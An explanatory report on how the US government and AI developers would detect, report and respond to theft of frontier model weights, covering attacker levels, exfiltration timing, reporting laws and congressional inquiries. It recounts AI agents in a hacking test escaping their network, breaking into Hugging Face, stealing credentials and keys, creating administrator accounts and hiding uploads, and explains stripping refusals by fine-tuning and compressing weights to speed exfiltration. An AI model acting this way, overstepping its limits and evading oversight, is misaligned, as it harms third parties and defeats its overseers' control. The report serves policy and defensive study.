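# How the US government would respond to the theft of a frontier AI model's weights

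## What are model weights, and what would a thief gain by taking them?

Model weights are the numbers that hold what an AI model has learned. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very long chains of simple calculations, and each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects the next. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly keep the weights secret. But the weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge. If someone stole the weights of one of the strongest American models, the developer, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department could all take part in the response. How much they could achieve would depend on who the thief was and what they took.

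Training produces the weights, which start out as more or less random numbers. A training program feeds the network text, compares the network's guess at each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns a question into numbers, combines them with the weights, and produces an answer a piece at a time. The weights don't change during inference, so a copy works exactly as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer still has its weights after a theft.

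Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that inference, or running a trained model, costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 12 trillion words. These prices are old, as are the models, but the gap has not closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

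A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about one terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Real models may be bigger. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, put the files of today's leading models at several terabytes in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She called exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a network, "non-trivial but possible". Size helps the defender somewhat, because a terabyte takes time to move and is easier to notice in network traffic than a stolen password.

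### What the file leaves out

Customers of a closed model have no access to its weights. They send questions to the developer's servers, where the developer checks accounts, limits use, filters questions and answers, keeps logs that staff can search, and can cut a customer off. The one-terabyte file of weights contains none of these controls. It also lacks the serving software, which spreads the calculations over many chips and handles requests. A thief has to supply that software and enough hardware to run the model.

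The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but this is a weak barrier. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND also thought an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights.

The thief also gets none of the developer's later improvements, and the developer cannot push fixes to the stolen copy.

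A thief who takes the weights also gets some of the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights. For example, a model refuses to help with a nerve agent because training adjusted its weights to make it refuse. The thief can weaken or remove these refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it for a short time on examples in which a model answers such requests. This costs far less than the original training. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and expect stolen models to share it.

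Developers can defend against misuse more effectively by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, than by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce some useful abilities. They also report that OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm and found that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This is only mildly reassuring about a frontier model, because OpenAI prepared gpt-oss for public release, and a developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to leave dangerous material out.

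### What the thief gets

The thief immediately gains a working model, which they can also modify or build on. According to Toner, they don't need the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars otherwise required to develop one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares this with the theft of a training technique, which is of little use to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Using stolen weights requires much less, and the weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

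A thief could also use a private copy to prepare attacks on the original. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed ones, because the provider's monitoring makes it harder to probe the closed models directly. Someone with the stolen weights could test attacks on an exact copy for as long as they liked, unobserved, and then try the results on the developer's live service.

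It is less clear how long the advantage would last. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft by a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead, which looks high for the model alone. Bengio and colleagues use an estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones in late 2025, so a thief would have gained perhaps a year over what anyone could download for free. However, the estimate averages over 39 benchmarks, which can hide a much larger lead in one dangerous skill. Developers also sometimes hold back a model that is stronger than anything they sell. And a state with its own AI industry could use the stolen model to speed up its research, which might extend the gain beyond a year.

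Selling access is probably a poor reason to steal a model's weights. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee says was written hastily, argues that a thief running a public service would lack the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. The exception would be a model that the public could not otherwise get and that was also unusually good for its running cost. The argument does not apply to a criminal group that wants the model for its own hacking, or to an intelligence service that never intends to sell anything.

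### Theft, distillation, unauthorised use and leaks

News coverage tends to run four different events together, and they call for different responses.

Someone steals a model's weights by copying the file that contains them without permission. The thief can then use the model offline, and the developer can't disable the copy by closing accounts or changing passwords.

Distillation requires no break-in, because one company simply asks another's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner recounts the most detailed case made public by April 2026, in which Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had also warned about distillation and named six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's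 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation transfers some abilities, but Toner is firm that it cannot steal a whole model. The copier still has to train its own, using its own chips and staff.

Unauthorised use means getting answers from a model without permission, while the weights stay on the developer's or its supplier's machines. The best-known case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release and offered in April 2026 to about 40 companies to find and fix holes in their own software. Members of a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's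 habits, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of training data. According to The Next Web, the group kept using the model for about two weeks, apparently not for attacks, and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

The *Fortune* headline described the group as "leaking" Mythos, but nothing in either account suggests that anyone copied the weights. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic could shut such a group out as soon as it found the route in. Criminals run the same kind of scheme for money. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes gangs that hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims' losses reached $1 million before they revoked the access. For a thief who only wants a model's answers,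 this is much easier than moving a terabyte of weights.

A leak starts with someone who holds the weights lawfully. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days a copy was circulating on the open internet. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND was referring to these two cases when it wrote that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A leak can be worse than a theft because a leaker usually makes the file public, while a spy has reason to keep it private. The legal position also differs, since investigators would be looking at a breach of contract or trust, possibly without any hacking.

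### Who could take them

RAND's study sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes all the abilities of the one below.

| Level | Kind of operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random targets |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
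| 3 | Organised crime and insiders | Major criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The same few states, with dedicated teams and very large resources behind a single target |

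The scale ranks operations, so the same state may run a level 4 operation routinely and a level 5 operation when its leaders badly want something. RAND counted 38 ways to reach the weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker control of a computer. Others involve bribery, extortion or tampering with equipment before delivery. Eight were probably feasible for states but not for operations at levels 1 to 3.

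Judgements from 2026 on how well developers would hold up are coarser than RAND's scale. The outlook is fairly good against levels 1 and 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the measures needed at the lower levels match ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They were writing about training techniques, but the matching measures for weights are just as ordinary: multifactor logins, encrypted storage, and a short list of servers allowed to hold the file.

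At level 3, the answer varies by company. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A commitment is weaker evidence of security than a test. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant danger, and the contractor in the Mythos affair shows that an insider can be someone far from head office.

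Defending weights against states looks harder. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect the slowest fixes, to hardware supply chains and buildings, to take years. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, ranks protection against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Companies may not manage it alone, partly because they cannot see governments' classified intelligence about attackers. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier developer could stop a level 5 operation, and a government planning its response would be unwise to assume that one could.

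### The record so far

According to Bengio and colleagues, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral cases were leaks rather than thefts.

Thieves have taken other things from AI companies. Toner lists an intruder who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned details of how it builds its technology, and Linwei Ding, a Google employee convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets, many of them about the company's AI chips. In the Mercor breach of spring 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data. That was training data, but it was four times the size of the one-terabyte model, so size alone will not prevent the theft of a weights file.

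Later incidents came closer to the models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October. The intruders got billing records, datasets and what Greig calls "other AI-related data", a vague phrase that leaves some doubt about what they took. None of these reports, which run to November 2026, confirms a theft of frontier weights.

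How reassuring that is depends on the attacker. An amateur or a criminal gang would probably reveal the theft by boasting, selling the weights or making a mistake. States are quieter. RAND noted in 2024 that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

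## How would a theft be noticed, and who would have to be told?

Copying leaves the original weights in place, so a theft is discovered only if someone notices traces of the copying or the thief does something visible with the copy. The FBI and other agencies can do little until then. Even after the developer learns of the theft, US law as of December 2026 often lets it decide whether to tell those agencies.

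### Signs of a theft

Unusual outbound traffic would probably give the earliest warning. Servers that run a model for customers mostly send out short answers, and training computers need to send little data outside, so a long, heavy flow to an unfamiliar address stands out. Monitoring software can alert staff during the copying, giving them a chance to stop it. But network monitoring would miss an insider who carries the weights out on a portable drive.

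A developer might catch that insider through access logs. These record which account opened the weights file, when, and from which machine, and the developer can set an alert for any account that reads the whole file without a known reason. Logs help less when the thief uses the login of an engineer who handles the weights every day, and a capable intruder may alter or delete them. They also cover only the systems the developer watches. A letter published by Rep. Latta cites reports that the Mythos intruders got in through a vendor's systems.

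Outsiders often discover a breach before the victim does. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 had learned of them from someone else. If a state backed the theft, the warning could come from an intelligence agency that saw the data crossing a foreign network or overheard people discussing it. The Washington Times reported in 2025 that an NSA centre was seeking to work with selected AI companies. But a company would be unwise to count on a tip. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). An agency might also delay a warning, or leave out the useful details, to protect its source.

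Criminals may announce the theft themselves. An extortionist has to prove the threat is real, usually by sending a sample. The developer can quickly compare a sample of weights with its own file, and numbers from an unaltered copy will match exactly.

Finally, a theft may be noticed when the model turns up somewhere else. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, anyone could download the file and see what it was. A stolen model running behind a private service is harder to spot, because investigators would have to recognise it from its answers. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which had studied the AI labs for the State Department. Harris said a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. That is weak evidence, because a spy might never let outsiders use the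 stolen model.

In Mandiant's 2024 cases, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 11 days. The median was 5 days when the attacker revealed the breach, typically by demanding a ransom, 10 when the victim's own staff found it, and 26 when another outsider reported it. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Skilled spies can stay hidden much longer. In September 2025, Google's threat researchers described a campaign they linked to China, in which intruders stayed inside American technology companies, law firms and other organizations for an average of 393 days.

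### Copying time and detection

The size of a weights file gives the defender some time. Sending one terabyte over a connection running at 10 megabits a second takes a little over nine days. At 1 gigabit a second it takes a little over two hours, and the thief could be finished before anyone had looked into the first alert.

| Outbound speed | One terabyte | Four terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 37 days |
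| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours |

A developer can slow a theft by capping the traffic that leaves the machines holding its weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. It aimed to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to finish before the company noticed.

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for responses to customers, but text responses take up very little. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A server with 10,000 such users would send out only about 300 megabytes a day, and at that rate sending a terabyte would take about nine years. Images, voice and especially video need much more capacity, so a developer that offers them has to set a higher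 cap or serve them from separate machines.

Slower copying also gives monitoring more time to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability of detection each day. If that probability were 5%, the defender would catch 99% of thieves who needed 90 days to copy the weights, but only 37% of those who needed nine.

Their main finding is that a thief could compress a model far more than developers do for everyday use, with little loss of ability. In their calculations, this cut the copying time from months to days. The compression experiments used open-weight models much smaller than those at the frontier, and the timings come from a simple mathematical model roughly fitted to GPT-4, so the results are not a forecast for any particular company. Still, a developer that sets its cap by the full size of the file is probably overestimating how long a thief would need to copy it.

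Even without compression, an intruder could send out a terabyte in about nine days at 10 megabits a second. Mandiant's median intruder stayed for 11 days. An intruder who stayed for 393 days could send out a terabyte 42 times at that speed, although they would need some of that time to find the file and get access to it.

### Reporting duties

Four sets of rules might require a developer to report a theft. Two are state laws about AI, one is a federal law about critical infrastructure, and one protects investors.

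| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
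| Federal, CIRCIA | Final rule not yet in force | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | No set fine; a subpoena, then a court case |
| Federal, securities rule | Adopted in July 2023 | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Civil penalties that vary by case |

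The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and nobody gets hurt, this clause requires no report. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a reportable incident, which for stolen weights means after the harm has occurred. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

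Another clause could apply earlier, but only if the model itself took part in the theft. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A model that helped to smuggle out its own weights might fit that description even if nobody had yet been harmed.

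The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights. Failing to follow the framework carries the same penalty as failing to report an incident. A company that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft would therefore risk a fine if it kept quiet, but the law doesn't require that promise. Employees could also tell the government about a theft. The law protects staff who work on the risk of such incidents when they go to a federal authority, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Whether a concealed theft met that test would depend on what the stolen model could do.

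A report to California might not reach Washington quickly. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), state officials may share incident reports with the federal government but don't have to, and before sharing them they must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. Like that law, it covers unauthorised access to weights only when death or injury follows, so it leaves out weights that a thief has copied but not yet used to hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so it creates no duty to report a theft discovered in December 2026. Both state laws could also face a federal challenge, because President Trump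 ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, looks better suited to a silent theft. The act left CISA to write the detailed rule, and the agency's 2024 proposal would count a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident even if no one was physically harmed. The theft of a model's weights would probably qualify on the day the developer discovered it.

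But CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A company can report voluntarily, using a form that CISA updated in November, which includes a question about whether an insider was involved. CISA can protect the information from public disclosure.

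It's also unclear whether CIRCIA would cover every frontier developer. The law applies to certain organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as Inside Privacy explains, and AI is not one of them. A large developer could plausibly count as part of the information technology sector, and the 2024 proposal would cover most sizeable companies in the 16 sectors. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the proposal, so the final rule may cover fewer companies. In May 2025 Nicholas Andersen, a former cyber official in the first Trump administration, told the House Judiciary Committee that it might be time to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure. Doing so would remove some of the doubt about whether developers are covered.

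The securities rule doesn't depend on physical harm either. As adopted in 2023, it requires a company to disclose a cyber incident that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft of weights could meet that test before anyone misused them. Materiality is easier to establish for a company whose value rests on one or two models than for Alphabet or Microsoft, which might argue that losing exclusive control of a single model barely changes their prospects. The rule covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares, so a privately held developer may have no duty under it. The four business days allowed for disclosure start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when the theft happens or is discovered. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

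Public disclosure could also alert the thief. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and companies request a delay through the FBI. The rule therefore gives a listed developer a reason to call the FBI early, though it doesn't require this. The SEC can also penalize companies that mislead investors about a breach. Unisys, an IT services company, paid $4 million in 2024 to settle SEC charges that it had played down its exposure to hackers.

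### Whether a developer must tell the FBI

No federal rule written for AI developers appears to require them to tell the FBI or an intelligence agency that someone has copied their weights. Some developers may still have to report a theft because they work for the government.

A Defense Department regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, requires companies with clearance to hold classified information to report promptly to the nearest FBI field office any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. A cleared developer that suspected a foreign intelligence service would have to make that report. If the evidence pointed to an ordinary criminal gang, it might not have to report under the same rule. In the first hours the developer may not know which it is facing, but the rule applies even if espionage is only possible. A clearance also belongs to a particular legal entity, so lawyers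 might have to work out whether the entity that lost the weights was the one that held the clearance.

Other contractor rules focus on the government's data. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about incidents affecting systems that hold certain defence information. Planned rules would also set a 72-hour deadline for federal contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information" (government information that is sensitive but not secret), according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). A developer's own commercial weights would not normally fall into either category, but the developer could have to report the incident if the intruder also reached a customer agency's files.

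The FBI would learn of most thefts quickly only if the developer chose to report them. The developer would have good reasons to do so, since it can't search a suspect's home or read foreign intelligence. It would also have reasons to wait, including the risk of leaks, lawsuits and awkward questions about its security.

### Questions from Congress

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. In the letter, which appears in Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they asked each company for its policy on notifying the government if it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a Chinese or other foreign-linked actor accessed, copied or exfiltrated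 weights. They asked any company without such a policy to say so and explain why.

A policy with those terms would go well beyond the state laws, because it would apply to a suspicion even if no injury had occurred. The senators asked the same about cases in which an AI model tries to exfiltrate weights on its own. They also asked how many people have privileged access to the weights and whether each company believes it can robustly secure them against Chinese attackers.

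Banks' office gave May 26 as the deadline for replies, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave May 20. It is unclear whether any of the nine companies replied in writing. Some of the discussion may have been private, since Axios also reported that Congress was holding classified briefings with leading AI companies.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, followed in the autumn with letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He asked for all their data on known attempts by hostile actors to obtain model weights, and for details of their defences, according to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Data on failed attempts would be especially useful to other developers, and the state laws don't require companies to report such attempts. The same report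 describes the Trump administration as fairly relaxed about the danger and inclined to trust existing arrangements and the industry's self-discipline. But Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told Khanna's committee that the country could not safeguard its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

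It is also unclear whether Khanna has received answers. OpenAI and Anthropic did reply to a different letter, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and dozens of colleagues sent in August 2026 about recent security lapses at the two companies. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar acknowledged that both had provided some information but complained that neither had been as open as the letter demanded.

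## What could the developer do in the first hours and days?

The developer can act before any federal agency because it controls the machines and can change its own network without anyone's permission. It can interrupt copying still in progress, save the evidence, and work out which model was stolen and what that model can do. Changes to the developer's own systems will not affect a complete copy that has already left them.

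No company is publicly known to have dealt with the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest well-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where the intruders were OpenAI's models. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, using software tools and working for long periods without a human directing each step. Their network should have kept them off the internet, but some got out and, looking for the test's answers, broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They copied credentials, private data and four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, so both companies had to remove intruders.

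### Stopping the copying and closing the way in

If the thief may still be copying the weights out, the developer's first job is to cut the outbound connections of every machine that holds them. Stopping the transfer partway helps because a model missing a large part of its weights probably won't give useful answers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company at first blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research workloads on July 20, with no effect on its products. Blocking traffic would be more disruptive if the compromised machines were also serving customers.

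The developer also has to revoke the passwords, keys and login tokens that the intruder used, and then look for a second way in, which OpenAI missed on its first attempt. On July 5 its responders found that someone had taken over a server that supplied software packages to the test machines. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

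Changing passwords may not be enough either. On July 13 the agents stole a signing key, the secret a system uses to mark login tokens as genuine. Six days later, agents running on another OpenAI model found key material that the earlier ones had left behind and made themselves a new administrator login. A developer therefore has to replace both credentials and the keys used to issue them, and rebuild compromised machines. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

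Rebuilding a machine destroys evidence, so responders should copy its disks and logs first. They need those records to establish which files were taken. Traffic volumes can help, but the contents of the traffic may be unreadable. The agents, for example, encrypted one private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it. If weights were stolen, the developer would want to know whether the file was complete, whether it was encrypted, and whether the thief also got the key.

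The developer would also need to know which version the thief stole. Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and some have fewer safeguards than the released version. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that it had locked down the weights of the model family behind the intrusion. It then found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on July 29. A developer without a good inventory of its copies could take days to identify the stolen one.

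### Reading the logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Its staff first sent them to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines instead. It estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left its network. It later published a fuller timeline covering about 17,600 actions.

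A frontier developer can run its own models without the customer-facing filters, so it would be less likely to be blocked in this way. A supplier or smaller cloud host caught up in the same theft might well be blocked. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. Five Democratic senators argued in a letter published by Senator Schiff (2026) that American models' refusals had left Hugging Face dependent on a Chinese model.

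### Warning other companies

Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the break-in at Hugging Face when they compared evidence. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had exchanged those details on July 17, they might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's model three days sooner.

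After a theft of weights, the developer would have similar reasons to warn its cloud hosts, which may hold traffic records the developer can't see, and its software suppliers. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package server, about the first flaw on July 6. Rival developers need the warning too because they may use the same software or contractors, though the developer may be reluctant to describe its weaknesses to competitors.

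The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a dedicated centre for sharing AI security information. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was still asking Congress to modernise the law on information sharing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

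### What only the developer can know

The government would quickly ask how dangerous the stolen model was. If the model was already on sale, outsiders would have some idea. But the model that did most of the hacking in July was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. If a thief had taken it, officials would have depended on OpenAI to tell them what it could do and how much hardware it takes to run, which affects who could use it.

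The most useful test results would be those from the model without its outer safeguards, since the thief would run it that way. OpenAI would have some of these results on the first day, because it already switches off its misuse filters during hacking tests to estimate the most a model can do.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. These outer safeguards aren't in the weights file, so a thief wouldn't get them with the weights. However, the test measured what models did on their own initiative, and a thief who wants to attack someone will tell the model to do it. To assess that risk, the developer would have to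 test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. If it hadn't already done this, the testing could take longer than the first few days.

### Why switching off the service doesn't help

A developer can shut down its own service quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the senators' letter.

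The order worked because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. A thief with the weights would not need those servers, and nobody can recall copied weights, as Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). OpenAI stopped all use of its prototype on July 25. As far as anyone knows, this ended the danger from that model, because OpenAI had the only copies. If someone had stolen the weights, the thief could have kept using the model after OpenAI stopped.

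The developer may still have to take some servers offline to get the intruder out. It might also change the live service if the thief could use the stolen copy to practise attacks on that service.

### Whether to watch the intruder

Investigators sometimes want to leave an intruder in place to find every foothold and learn who is behind the attack. A 2020 advisory from CISA and its counterparts in four allied countries warned against blocking an attacker's servers or resetting passwords too early, because the attacker may notice and switch to other routes. Waiting is riskier when the intruder is stealing model weights, because each hour may let them copy more of the model. In an hour, an attacker could copy less than half a percent of a one-terabyte file at 10 megabits a second, but almost half of it at 1 gigabit a second.

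A developer could slow the connection rather than cut it, and watch what the intruder did next, if it was sure there was no faster route out. If it wasn't sure, it should cut the connection. If the intruder had already taken the whole file, the developer would have more to gain from watching, although the intruder might not stay long.

Failing to act on an alert is different from choosing to watch. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Its on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents reached Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

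### Lawsuits and customers' privacy

Early disclosure helps other potential victims, but it also gives lawyers information they can use against the developer. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face hack on July 21, a day after making the connection. By August 4, attorneys general from 15 states had told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

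Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic experts, partly to try to keep the findings confidential in court. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside counsel. The findings don't always stay confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report that its lawyers had commissioned. Hiring experts through lawyers can also delay the release of details that the FBI needs. Staying silent is risky too, apart from any reporting duties. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal inquiry by concealing a breach.

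Handing over evidence can also expose customers, because the servers that run a model may hold their conversations alongside traces of the intruder. The Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services can voluntarily share with the government about their customers' messages, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the provider's own property. It is unclear how far the act covers chatbot conversations. A developer could start by giving the FBI network records and the access logs for the weights, which should contain few conversations, and wait for a warrant before handing over the rest. If the thief got in through a research network, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer might have very little customer data to separate out.

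### What the companies disclosed, and how Congress judged it

| Date in 2026 | Company | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; the company had told law enforcement |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, including one that it had not released |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The models had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services |
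| August 26 | OpenAI | A full technical report, including warning signs from May, June and early July |

OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" in its first statement and described its findings as preliminary. It later found that a team inside the company had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July 5 alert did not realise how significant this was. In August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response. In September, it said its models might also have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026).

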